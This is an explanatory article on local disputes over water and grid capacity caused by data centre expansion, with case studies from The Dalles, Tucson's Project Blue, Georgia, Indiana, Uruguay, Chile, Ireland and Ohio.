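# Local conflicts over water and grid capacity from data centre expansion

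## What a data centre takes from a locality, and who decides

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses the servers behind websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). It draws electricity from the same grid as nearby homes and usually takes water from the same mains. It also pays tax to the same local governments, unless it wins an exemption. Local conflicts begin when residents, developers and utilities disagree about how much power and water a new data centre may use, and who should pay to expand the grid and water supply.

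US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. The laboratory expects the share to reach 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3%, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projects 9 to 17%. *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), attributes about half of that year's growth in US electricity demand to data centres. The load is spread unevenly across the country. In Oregon, data centres' share of electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). In Virginia, Dominion Energy estimates that data centres bought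 28% of the electricity its subsidiary there sold last year.

### What a large facility needs

Developers of the biggest sites look first for hundreds of megawatts (MW) of power and a quick grid connection, then for fibre-optic links, cheap land with room to expand, water and favourable tax terms. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, draws this list from the siting literature and adds that access to power often overrides concern about water. Utilities call these sites large loads, meaning customers big enough, usually at tens of megawatts or more, to need their own connection study or prices.

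Data centres draw power almost continuously. Training an AI model runs thousands of chips near full power for days or months. In their review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) compare this load, on the hourly scale that grid planners use, to a factory that never closes. The power used to answer users' requests rises and falls over the day and week, but data centre operators can seldom postpone that work without keeping users waiting. Demand can also change sharply within seconds. In July 2026 a fault on one transmission line led data centres in Northern Virginia to drop more than 3,000 MW of demand at once, and grid operators had to bring the region's voltage back to normal.

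A connection date can matter to a developer as much as the number of megawatts. The Berkeley model assumes that AI chips last five years on average, so a wait of two or three years is expensive. It also implies that data centres will need about 17.4 gigawatts (GW) of new grid connections every year to 2030. The most the US grid has ever connected in one year is 7.1 GW, according to a BloombergNEF figure reported by Tom's Hardware (2026). The two figures may be measured slightly differently, but the gap is wide enough to explain the queue. The gap is also a reason for some caution about the 2030 forecasts, because Smith and colleagues leave limits on grid power out of their model.

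Data centres also request more grid capacity than they use. Smith and colleagues estimate that they use only about half of the connection capacity they hold, because operators keep spare equipment and need room for maintenance. A utility that plans for the full request may overbuild, while one that plans for half risks a shortage if the campus later uses its full connection.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres and public water systems, describes two stages of cooling. First, air or a sealed loop of liquid carries heat away from the servers without consuming water. Then the building sheds that heat outdoors, either by evaporating water (evaporative cooling) or by passing outside air over coils (dry cooling). A developer who calls a campus "closed-loop" may be describing only the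 first stage. One Indiana campus recirculates the water around its servers but has reserved 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of public supply for the hottest days.

### Peak days and headroom

Four terms recur in disputes over water. Withdrawal is the water a customer takes from the system. Consumption is the part of that water that evaporates or otherwise does not come back. A customer's peaking factor is its highest daily use divided by its average daily use. Headroom is the part of a system's peak capacity that existing customers leave unused.

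Take an invented town whose waterworks can deliver 10 MGD. Its residents and firms withdraw 5 MGD on average, with a peaking factor of 1.7, so on the hottest day they need 8.5 MGD and leave 1.5 MGD of headroom. A data centre now applies. It would average only 0.3 MGD, but its peaking factor is 6:

- average use: 5 + 0.3 = 5.3 MGD, barely half of capacity
- peak use: (5 × 1.7) + (0.3 × 6) = 10.3 MGD, more than the works can deliver

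The developer can truthfully tell the council that the campus would add 6% to the town's yearly water use, and the water manager can still be right that the system has no room for its peak demand. A factory with the same average use and a peaking factor of 2 would fit easily. Han and colleagues find that data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with consumption of roughly 12% for public water users in general. At those rates, the campus would raise the town's water consumption by almost 38%, leaving less water for users downstream.

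The invented peaking factor of 6 is within the range of 3 to 10 that Han and colleagues estimate for data centres, depending on climate and cooling design. They estimate 1.5 to 2.5 for other users taken together. A campus that evaporates water on only a few days a year has both a low annual total and a very high peaking factor. Tanks can smooth demand over hours, but they do little in a heatwave that lasts for weeks.

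Actual headroom is often smaller than such a subtraction suggests. A utility may have promised some of it to other applicants, and a single undersized pump station or sewer main can block a connection even when the treatment plant has spare capacity. Grids have the same problem. Mughees and colleagues point out that a state with surplus generation may have little firm capacity at the substation where a developer wants to connect a campus, because lines, transformers and voltage support set the limit there.

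### The exchange between water and power

Evaporative cooling uses little electricity. Without it, fans and chillers use more, especially on the afternoons when household air conditioning also peaks. Amazon made the best-known claim about the size of this effect when announcing its campuses in northwest Louisiana. In the passage that the American Public Power Association quoted, the company expects to cool with outside air for 87% of the year and with water for less than 13%, and says this cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35% at the summer peak. Amazon (2026) says it will switch to water at roughly 85 degrees Fahrenheit and promises up to $400 million for public water infrastructure.

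The 25 to 35% is the company's own figure, and the quoted passage gives no baseline. Han and colleagues read it as a saving compared with waterless dry cooling. If a campus with 100 MW of computing equipment draws 110 MW in total with evaporative cooling, it would have to draw about 147 to 169 MW with dry cooling for the claim to hold. Among the twelve companies whose 2024 figures Han and colleagues tabulate, none averaged more than 146 MW per 100 MW of computing over the year. Power draw on hot afternoons is well above the annual average, so a 25% saving is believable for those hours, but 35% is harder to believe. Elsewhere in their paper, Han and colleagues use a wider range of 10 to 35%.

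Evaporative cooling for 100 MW of computing needs a peak water allocation of about 0.5 to 2.5 MGD, and more in hot climates. If the water utility refuses that allocation, the grid must meet roughly 12 to 59 MW of extra peak demand. Where power is short, the developer and the electric utility both have reason to press for evaporative cooling, which leaves the water utility to meet the peak instead.

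The burdens of supplying water and power fall on different people. Utilities can spread extra power demand across a regional grid, but they can seldom move water far, so a water shortage stays in the town. A town may therefore benefit from insisting on dry cooling even where the region as a whole would be better off if the town supplied the water. Dry cooling can still use water indirectly, because many power plants evaporate water, though usually from rivers and not from the drinking supply. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which water stress forces less efficient cooling, which raises power demand and therefore the amount of water that power plants use.

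Data centres could ease the conflict by timing their use of water and power. Han and colleagues suggest that a campus with both water-based and electric cooling should use electric cooling at midday, when solar output is high and evaporation is greatest, and save its water for the hours when the grid has the least spare capacity. This requires the water utility and the grid operator to plan together, but they rarely answer to the same authority.

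### Who can refuse what

The division of powers below is typical of the United States, though details vary by state.

| Body | Controls | Wants | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town or county | Zoning, building permits, annexation (bringing land inside town limits) | Tax revenue and jobs without angry neighbours | Rezoning, a permit or annexation |
| Water utility | Connections to mains and sewers | Enough supply on the hottest day; money for new works | A connection that exceeds its headroom |
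| Electric utility | Local wires, connection studies, service contracts | More sales and, if investors own it, a return on new equipment | A date or size its network cannot carry; seldom the customer outright |
| State regulator | Retail electricity prices and, in many states, new plants and lines | Reliable service at defensible prices | A special contract, or a cost the utility wants customers to cover |
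| Grid operator | Regional transmission planning and wholesale markets | Enough generation at peak | Service before upgrades, where its rules allow |
| Federal regulator | Interstate transmission and wholesale market rules | Reliability and equal access | A grid operator's proposed rules |
| State legislature | Tax law and the powers of state and local bodies | Investment, and bills that voters will accept | A tax exemption or, through a moratorium, new projects |

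The boundaries between these powers are in dispute. In June 2026, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) warned that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to deal with large loads, the trade publication Utility Dive reported (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the operator of the largest US regional grid. PJM had wanted to curtail, or temporarily cut, supply to large loads that came without matching new generation. FERC found that this part of the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, PJM had a new proposal to study requests from large loads and from power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file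 closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Each body can block the part of a project that touches its own system. A town that rejects a campus keeps its land and water, but if the developer builds in the next county on the same grid, the town's residents may still pay toward the power plants and lines that serve the campus. Akinade and colleagues found no decision framework that considers a facility's demand, the state of its water source and the limits of local infrastructure together.

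### How one customer changes everyone's bill

That is possible because of how regulated prices work. A utility adds up its yearly costs, including a return on what it has invested, and the regulator decides which of them customers must cover. Most of the cost of pipes, wires and plants is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much customers use. The utility pools these costs and divides them among classes of customers, such as households and industry. It then divides each class's share by expected sales to set a tariff, the approved prices and conditions for that class. A new customer changes both the total cost and the number of units sold over which it is spread, so its arrival can raise or lower bills for ratepayers, the customers who pay regulated prices.

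Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year and the existing network can serve it, the charge falls to 8 cents for everybody. If the utility needs new equipment that costs $50 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents. If the utility builds the equipment but the data centre never opens, the other customers pay 15 cents.

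The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also says that new demand can lower prices where a system has spare supply and raise them where supply is tight. It describes data centres as especially likely to trigger new investment because they are large, concentrated and arrive faster than utilities can build. Regulators can assign the extra $50 million to the data centre alone under the principle of cost causation, which holds that whoever makes a cost necessary should pay it. If they leave it in the common pool, critics call this cost shifting. Much of the argument over electricity bills is about which costs a given campus caused, which is hard to settle for a power plant or a long transmission line that serves a whole region. Wholesale capacity prices, which also affect bills, are even harder to trace to one customer.

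### What kinds of evidence exist

Federal surveys of electricity sales do not separate data centres from other commercial and industrial customers, as Fortune notes, and operators usually publish water use as a yearly total for a whole fleet. Site-level facts therefore come largely from local records such as water agreements, council minutes and utility filings. These records show what a developer asked for and what a town promised, often down to the gallon. They are weaker evidence of actual use, because developers commonly reserve more than they expect to need, and they over-represent places where someone fought to make the documents public. Meter readings and other engineering measurements show actual use at the sites that release them, but not who paid.

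Akinade and colleagues rank their sources in this order: peer-reviewed research, government documents, company disclosures and investigative reporting. That order makes sense for a physical quantity such as river flow. But in a dispute over one town's spare capacity, a signed contract may well be better evidence than a published model.

Evidence about money is less direct. Capacity auctions pay power plants in advance to be available at peak times. Accounts of these auctions record real prices, but to work out what data centres added, an analyst must compare those prices with the result of a hypothetical auction without them. Statistical studies cover many places and years, but cause and timing are hard to establish from them. Ma finds that US counties with more data-centre floor space add more generating capacity. Ma also reports a sharp rise in the third year after a county's first data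 centre, but the plausible range runs from below zero to more than twice the estimate. Simulations can estimate future effects, but their results depend on their inputs. When Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers answering users' requests work harder and draw more power while idle, their estimate for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh.

Polls measure what people tell an interviewer about data centres, often before anyone has proposed one nearby. Local ballots record actual votes, but only in places where opponents or officials managed to put the question to voters. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can explain why a town and a developer fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. Its conclusions hold only if the gains and losses in the model resemble the real ones, which have to come from contracts, meter readings and bills.

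## Disputes over water in local records

### The Dalles, Oregon

Google opened its first data centre in The Dalles, a small town on the Columbia River, in 2006. In 2012 it used 104 million gallons of city water, about 12% of the town's total. By 2024 it used 434 million gallons a year, or 1.19 million gallons a day, about a third of the total. Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, published the city's figures after a public records request. The town's population grew by 12% over the same years, to about 16,200. Based on the two shares, Google accounts for well over half of the growth in the town's water use.

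In 2021 Google planned two more buildings in The Dalles, and one of its subsidiaries offered the city $28.5 million of water works: two wells, two storage tanks and several pump stations. The company would also hand over part of the groundwater rights of a closed aluminium smelter whose site it had bought. In return, the city would guarantee it a set amount of water every year. The council authorised the agreement on 8 November 2021. The next day Google signed a second agreement, with the city and Wasco County, that cut property taxes on the new data centres for their first 15 years. Google's tax agreements there now reduce the property tax on its data centres by 92%, according to *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026). The company paid $7.3 million in 2025.

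Dave Anderson, the city's retired public works director, objects to describing the water works as given in exchange for the tax cut. The text of the agreements supports him, because only the infrastructure agreement mentions the $28.5 million. But council minutes from that month record Mayor Richard Mays calling the two agreements "closely related", and Google announced them together.

The city's new groundwater rights carry a risk for farmers and households whose wells draw on the same aquifer. Oregon declared the aquifer under The Dalles a critical groundwater area in 1959, after its level had fallen sharply for most of a decade. The level recovered after the smelter closed in 2000, and the state's local watermaster partly credits the closure. Heavy pumping under the new rights could reverse some of that recovery.

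When the council voted, the public did not know how much water Google used. The Oregonian newspaper had asked for the figures, and the company argued that they were a trade secret. Accounts of the resulting lawsuit conflict. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water*, an article in the Sierra Club's magazine, that the city sued the newspaper, while Ehrlich writes that the newspaper sued the city. A press caption printed with Ahmed's article refers to a dropped lawsuit "seeking to keep the information confidential", which is consistent with the city having sued. Either way, the city gave in and released the records, and Google paid the city's legal fees. In March 2026 Mays told a public meeting that the city's position on disclosure "is coming back to haunt us today".

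The current dispute is over The Dalles' plan to raise its dam and enlarge its reservoir from 900 to about 3,000 acre-feet by about 2040. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so Google used roughly 1,330 acre-feet in 2024.) The city takes about 80% of its water from the Dog River, which drains the foothills of Mount Hood. The US Forest Service owns the surrounding land and can refuse a permit. Before deciding, it would study the effects on threatened salmon and steelhead, which need the river's cold water.

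A bill from Representative Cliff Bentz would remove that obstacle by giving the city 150 acres of Mount Hood National Forest. The House has passed the bill, but Ahmed reported that it still needed Senate approval in early May 2026. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

City officials deny that the reservoir is for Google. "Google is really not a factor in this at all," Mays told Ehrlich. The city has planned to enlarge the reservoir since 1991, 15 years before the first data centre opened. According to a 2006 plan, the city could raise the dam enough for the reservoir to hold 1,970 acre-feet.

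Later records make the denial harder to accept in full. In 2020 city staff told the Forest Service that the existing reservoir would meet the town's needs for at least another ten years. A year later they brought the council three studies, funded by Google, that showed a need for more capacity, partly for Google's new buildings. The proposed reservoir is 52% larger than the one in the 2006 plan. The city's 2024 master plan also allows for an unnamed new industrial customer using about 1 MGD. Anderson says this customer is not Google. If so, the city is planning for another 1 MGD on top of Google's current use. Ahmed says the city expects residential demand to grow by 45% over 50 years and non-residential demand by 200%. The city wanted a bigger reservoir before Google needed one, but population growth alone poorly explains the size and timing of the current plan.

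Residents will pay for much of the expansion. The city expects to spend about $260 million on its water system over 20 years, including $70 million for the reservoir. Revenue from Google, including property taxes, should cover almost a quarter of the total. Loans and higher water rates will cover the rest, and the master plan includes a forecast that residential rates will rise by 99% by 2036. That forecast covers the whole programme, including a replacement treatment plant, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to Google. The company accounts for a third of annual water use, but that figure leaves out peak demand, so it doesn't settle how much Google should pay.

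### Project Blue: the offer and the refusal

The Dalles agreed to supply its data centres and then looked for more water, whereas Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply a planned campus and the developer went ahead anyway. In 2023 staff of Pima County, which surrounds the city, began negotiating the sale of county land on Tucson's south-eastern edge for the campus, code-named Project Blue. The price was $20,875,000 for 290.3 acres, according to the *Special Action Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the project's opponents. On 17 June 2025 the county's elected supervisors approved the rezoning and the sale to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The sale contract depended on Tucson annexing the land, which would have given the campus access to city water.

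Beale offered to cool the campus mainly with reclaimed water, a supply of treated wastewater and cleaned-up groundwater that the city keeps separate from its drinking water. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page lists the terms:

- The developer would build a reclaimed-water pipeline and a basin for recharging the aquifer, together worth more than $100 million, and give them to the city's water utility.
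- Two sites, one of them inside the city, would use 1,910 acre-feet a year on average, or about 1.7 MGD. That was 6% of the reclaimed supply.
- The developer would replace every gallon used, either through its own conservation and supply projects or by paying the city about $750 per acre-foot on top of normal rates.
- The contract would cap water use at each site, with penalties for exceeding the cap.

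The city's yearly supply of reclaimed water, about 32,000 acre-feet, exceeded the 11,000 to 14,000 that existing customers used. The city already stored some of the remainder underground and released some into the Santa Cruz River, where it supports wildlife. The first phase would also have used drinking water for cooling for up to two years, until the pipeline was ready. In its fact sheet, *Project Blue* (2025), the City of Tucson gave the campus's allocations only as annual averages, although it noted that designers size cooling systems for the hottest days. Residents therefore had no figure for peak demand during the period when the campus would share their drinking water.

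At full use of both sites, the replacement charge would have come to about $1.4 million a year, which was small for a project with a first-phase investment of $3.6 billion. It was fair to ask whether $750 could buy an extra acre-foot of water in southern Arizona every year. The city said it would tie the charge to the recent cost of projects that supply extra water and raise it with inflation.

The city also stood to gain tax revenue. Consultants working for the regional chamber of commerce, the county and the city projected $97 million for Tucson over ten years and 180 permanent jobs. But officials had negotiated under confidentiality agreements, which the city manager conceded had left a "communication void". Hundreds of residents came to public meetings to object. In August 2025 the council unanimously refused to annex the land and ended the negotiations. It then passed an ordinance requiring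 large water users to apply to the council for a supply. *Tucson is set to approve changes for large water users* (Casanova, 2026) reports that critics thought both the ordinance and the amendments due before the council a year later were too weak.

### How the dispute moved from water to power

The council could withhold city water, but the county had already approved the sale and the rezoning. The annexation condition protected the buyer, Beale said, and the buyer waived it. On 25 August, Beale and the local utility, Tucson Electric Power (TEP), asked the Arizona Corporation Commission to approve a contract for 286 MW. TEP told the local newsroom AZ Luminaria that it was obliged to serve new customers in its territory. The decision belonged to the commission's five elected regulators in Phoenix, and no local body could veto the power supply.

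Beale also switched its cooling plan to a closed loop with air cooling, which it said would have no connection to the local water system, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*. Amazon Web Services, the expected operator, reportedly withdrew because of the change, leaving Beale to look for another customer.

Cooling without water should also have increased electricity demand, though the public figures do not isolate the increase. The city's fact sheet gave 250 to 350 MW for the first phase when the plan was to cool with water, and the contract for 286 MW falls inside that range. Even if evaporative cooling saves only 10% of peak demand, the low end of Han and colleagues' range, cooling without water would account for about 29 MW of a 286 MW summer peak.

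The commission approved the contract by four votes to one on 3 December 2025, after a nine-hour meeting at which most public speakers opposed it. According to AZ Luminaria's *Arizona Corporation Commission gives green light to Project Blue power agreement* (2025), the majority reasoned that the campus would get its power in any case. Without a special contract, the majority argued, it would connect under the standard rate for heavy users, and other customers would lose the contract's protections. "We don't get to say what they build," said Commissioner Rene Lopez.

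The contract runs for ten years. The customer must pay a minimum monthly bill, and to leave early it must give several years' notice and make a termination payment. According to KGUN 9's *ACC lets TEP energy supply agreement with Beale Infrastructure stand*, the commission's staff concluded that the agreement would not shift costs to other customers and could eventually lower fixed costs for most households. In this favourable case, a new customer helps pay for a network that already exists. But TEP said it would serve the campus from "existing and planned resources", and the planned resources still have to be paid for.

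Rachel Walden, the dissenting commissioner, worried that the customer might leave, and the project had no confirmed occupant on the day of the vote. Most of the comparable contracts she had seen in other states ran for 14 to 17 years and made a departing customer pay for the whole term. TEP answered that other growth in the region could use the equipment. The contract also did not require the campus's load to be curtailed in an emergency. TEP told the commission that it could meet the peak and could cut customers' use if necessary.

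The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, objected to a single clause, which allows changes to the electricity rate "only upon the mutual agreement" of TEP and the customer. Mayes reads this as letting the two parties choose a new rate schedule without the commission's approval, and says that the Arizona constitution reserves that decision for the commission. The clause, as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, could also be read as stopping either party from changing the rate alone. The commission let Mayes's request for a rehearing lapse by taking no action within 20 days. In February 2026 she appealed to the Maricopa County Superior Court, as reported in the Arizona Daily Independent's *AZ AG Appeals Corp Comm’s Approval of Tucson Electric Power Data Center* (2026). She asks the court to send the decision back with instructions to remove the clause, according to the Arizona Attorney General’s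 Office's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*. If she wins, the way the campus's rates are set might therefore change while its power supply stays in place.

### The lawsuit over the rezoning, and water again

The county closed the land sale on 24 December 2025. Three weeks later, members of the No Desert Data Center Coalition, the main group opposing the project, sued the county and its planning commission under Arizona's open-meetings law. County staff had signed a confidentiality agreement with the buyer around June 2024 and given the supervisors a term sheet with the price in February 2025. Yet the agenda for the rezoning hearing that April listed a data centre as one of several possible uses for the land. The plaintiffs call the other uses "phony" and want a judge to void the rezoning. AZ Luminaria read the agenda papers and found that they did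 mention a data centre, which weakens the plaintiffs' case. The court has to decide whether that mention was enough, given that staff already had a buyer and a price.

No ruling in either lawsuit had surfaced by early December 2026, and neither suit had stopped construction.

Building work also needs water, chiefly to keep down dust, and this brought the city back into the dispute. Tucson's water utility had issued a portable construction meter to a contractor, Ames Construction, which took it to the Project Blue site and used two acre-feet of city water, a trivial volume of about 650,000 gallons. The utility revoked the meter on 24 April 2026. According to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*, the city manager wrote to Beale that the city would provide no resource of any kind for the project, and asked the company to replace the water. Beale replied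 that the city had issued the permit in the normal course of business and that its contractor had followed standard procedure. Both accounts can be true if the clerk who issued the meter did not know where it was going. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reports that in July a Tucson recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash.

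The project now has its own wells. Their owner, Bobcat Tucson Water, holds state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, according to Kunichoff (2026) in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*. The table compares the two versions of the project.

| | Offer to the city, July 2025 | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Water-based | Closed loop with air cooling |
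| Water source | City drinking water for up to two years, then reclaimed water | Private wells |
| Yearly volume at the main site | 440 acre-feet in the first phase, 870 when complete | Permits for 96 acre-feet |
| New public water works | More than $100 million, paid for by the developer | No agreement |
| City's control over water use | Caps, charges and penalties by contract | None |
| First-phase power | 250 to 350 MW | 286 MW under contract |
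| First phase ready | As early as 2027 | By the end of 2028 |

The refusal saved water, since the well permits allow about a fifth of what the first phase would have used. But the wells draw groundwater, whereas most of the original supply would have been recycled. The city also no longer has a contract under which it could fine the campus or shut off its supply, and it gave up the pipeline and the projected tax revenue. Tucson residents still share an electric utility with the campus, so they remain exposed to anything the power contract doesn't cover.

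The developer's other promises also became less firm. Beale has pledged to match all its electricity use with renewable energy and to fund community projects. In AZ Luminaria's *Pima County rejects health review as Project Blue land sale nears closing* (2025), the company describes its commitments as "goodwill community contributions", which it was willing to put in writing as far as state law allowed. If the council had annexed the land, it could have written some of them into the development agreement. Opponents could reply that the agreement would have brought a campus that used much more water, and that the developer switched to air cooling only because the council refused.

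By September 2026, Pima County's supervisors had narrowly approved a 120-day pause on data centre projects while they revised the zoning code, according to *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium* (Cree, 2026). By then Project Blue was already under construction, and developers had since proposed campuses in neighbouring towns and in Cochise County.

### Newton County and Lebanon

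Tucson had spare reclaimed water and refused for other reasons. In Newton County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, the water supply itself is the limit. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta's data centre there used about 500,000 gallons a day, a tenth of the county's total water use. Some new applicants were asking for as much as 6 million gallons a day each, more than the whole county used. The county was heading for a water deficit by 2030, and residents faced rate increases of 33% over two years, compared with the usual 2% a year.

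Once the water authority signs a contract, it must be able to deliver the full 6 million gallons a day, even if the applicant needs that much on only a few days or never builds. The authority therefore has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can refuse, offer less or make the applicant pay for the new works in advance.

Lebanon, Indiana, north-west of Indianapolis, is due to make 8 million gallons of water a day (MGD) available to the Meta campus in 2031, but does not yet have the works to deliver it. The campus has closed-loop cooling but still uses public water in the hottest weather. Lebanon arranged in 2024 to bring in up to 25 MGD from Citizens Energy Group, the utility that supplies Indianapolis, to serve the campus and the rest of a large industrial district. If the 8 MGD comes from that supply, the campus's share will be almost a third.

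Pipes and treatment plants of that size take decades to pay off, while the computing equipment they serve may last five years. Two terms of such an agreement therefore matter more to residents than the company's headline contribution: whether the customer pays for its reserved peak or only for the gallons it uses, and who repays the remaining debt if the campus closes or changes its cooling. A campus that reserves 8 million gallons a day but draws that much for only two weeks a year would pay very little if billed by the gallon.

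### Uruguay and Chile

In Uruguay and Chile national bodies controlled the environmental permit, and in both countries Google changed its design.

Montevideo, the Uruguayan capital, nearly ran out of fresh water in the drought of 2023, and the state water company mixed salty estuary water into the public supply. Google was then planning a data centre in the neighbouring department of Canelones. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, took legal action to make the environment ministry release its figures on the project. The figures showed that it would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day (about 2 MGD), which The Guardian compared to the domestic use of 55,000 people. Google then submitted a new design with air cooling and began construction in 2024.

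In Chile, residents challenged an environmental permit that Google received in 2020 for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The data centre could have drawn up to 169 litres of water a second, or about 3.9 MGD, from an aquifer. In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly reversed the permit, holding that the assessment had to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. The court did not forbid the project, but in September 2024 Google gave up the original application and said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

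In all three places where public bodies or courts objected to a project's water use, the developer switched to air cooling. The Uruguayan ministry and the Chilean court could still rule on the redesigned projects, because a developer needs a national environmental permit wherever it builds in either country. Tucson could not, because the redesigned campus was just outside the city limits, where its authority ended. In Canelones and Santiago, as in Arizona, air cooling saves water but increases demand for electricity.

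### Which projects leave a record

Contested projects are not a random sample of data centres. Google's water use in The Dalles became public because a newspaper fought for it, and the Uruguayan figures became public because a researcher went to court. Much of the Project Blue record comes from public meetings, regulatory hearings and lawsuits that would not have happened, or would have drawn little notice, without organised opposition and reporting by several local newsrooms. Oregon has nearly 130 data centres, and John DeVoe, former director of the advocacy group WaterWatch of Oregon, told Ahmed that for the most part nobody knows where they get their water.

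This selection could bias the picture in either direction. Opponents may organise where water is scarcest, in which case the typical data centre burdens its town less than the disputed ones do. A utility with spare treatment capacity may gain a large customer, keep its rates down and never appear in a newspaper. But the heaviest burdens may fall on places with no reporter at the council meeting and no lawyer willing to take the case. A count of disputes cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would require a list of every application that data centres made to the water utilities of a whole state, including those that utilities approved without argument and those that developers withdrew.

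## Disputes over grid connections and power contracts

Hardly anyone outside the utilities knows how much water data centres have requested. Their electricity requests are better known, but the totals overstate what developers will build, because a developer can ask several utilities to serve one campus and then choose the one that can supply power earliest. This speculative demand, as utilities call it, complicates planning because they must decide which lines and power plants to build before they know which requests are real.

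### From a request to a live connection

Interconnection is the process that joins a customer to the grid. The details vary, but in the United States it usually goes like this:

1. The developer asks the local utility for a number of megawatts at a given site by a given date.
2. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and the regional grid operator checks the effect on the wider network.
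3. The utility gives the developer a list of upgrades, with an estimated cost and completion date.
4. The two sides sign a contract that sets upgrade payments, a minimum bill, the length of the commitment and the price of leaving early.
5. The utility builds the upgrades and energises the connection. The campus often opens well below its contracted load and grows into it.

Developers first compete for a place in the connection queue. Speculative requests lengthen everyone's wait and can distort the grid studies, because engineers model demand that never arrives. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), on large loads in PJM, collects complaints about both problems. One remedy is to charge for applying. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, takes a non-refundable $10,000 and a $100,000 deposit for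 its main study of a large load, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a detailed electrical simulation. These sums may deter a land speculator, but they are trivial for a company planning to spend billions. The Texas grid operator has proposed that applicants also disclose similar pending requests, which would expose duplicates more directly.

FERC considers 60 to 90 days reasonable for a grid connection study. The upgrades take longer, and a developer who can finish a campus in one or two years may wait much longer for a new line. Equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines can often be ready in one to three years, so FERC wants grid operators to consider it in every study and explain why if they reject it, but does not propose to make them use it.

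The utility and the developer then have to agree on financial terms. A substation or line lasts for decades, and the utility wants a commitment long enough to pay for it. The developer wants to be able to leave if its chips, customers or plans change. If it leaves, the utility may be left with a stranded asset, equipment that has lost its main user before it is paid off.

### Who gets scarce capacity in Ireland

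Ireland's national statistics office put data centres' share of the country's metered electricity at 5% in 2015. Akinade and colleagues cite a share of 22% for 2024 and a projection of 32% for 2026. Much of the load is around Dublin, where the grid had too little capacity for all the campuses developers wanted.

In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Irish energy regulator, told the network companies to judge each data centre's application by whether the site was in a constrained area, whether the centre could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce its demand when asked. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then in effect stopped offering new connections in the Dublin area and said it did not expect to resume before 2028. The regulator's direction was about the security of the electricity supply, although Akinade and colleagues describe the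 halt as a response to pressure on both water and energy.

EirGrid's halt on new Dublin connections still let companies with existing contracts keep filling their buildings. Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, although almost no new contracts were signed in Dublin. In effect, EirGrid allocated capacity by contract date. A firm that had reserved more than it needed in 2019 could still grow into its reservation, while a newcomer with a better site or a more flexible load had to wait or go elsewhere. Some developers applied for gas connections instead so that they could generate their own power.

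The share rose by only about one percentage point between 2023 and 2024. It would have to rise by five points a year to reach the projected 32% in 2026, so the projection looks too high.

The regulator replaced the halt with a general policy in December 2025. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full requested demand and sells into the wholesale market. It must also cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, although it has several years after connection to reach that level. Location still counts in connection decisions, and the network companies must publish where capacity is available.

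Under these rules, a new campus can avoid part of the shortage by paying for a power plant. Because it pays from the start, other customers don't have to cover the plant's cost if the campus closes. Environmental groups object that most of the new generators will burn gas. The renewable requirement only partly addresses this, because a campus can meet a yearly total with wind power and still run gas engines on calm evenings. Smaller firms may also find the cost too high, which would again favour the companies that connected early.

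### Screening out speculative demand in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the electric utility for Columbus and much of the rest of the state, stopped signing contracts with new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023. Developers had asked it for more than 30 GW, far more than its transmission lines could carry, and it could not tell how much of this they meant to build.

In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved a special tariff for new data centres above 25 MW. The customer must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including a build-up period of up to four years in which the contracted amount rises in steps. The customer must also prove it can afford the project and pay an exit fee if it cancels.

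The minimum payment also discourages real projects from reserving more capacity than they need. Suppose a campus reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW, roughly the ratio that the Berkeley laboratory considers typical. It would pay for 85 MW. If it had reserved 60 MW, it would pay for 51 MW and still have 10 MW to spare.

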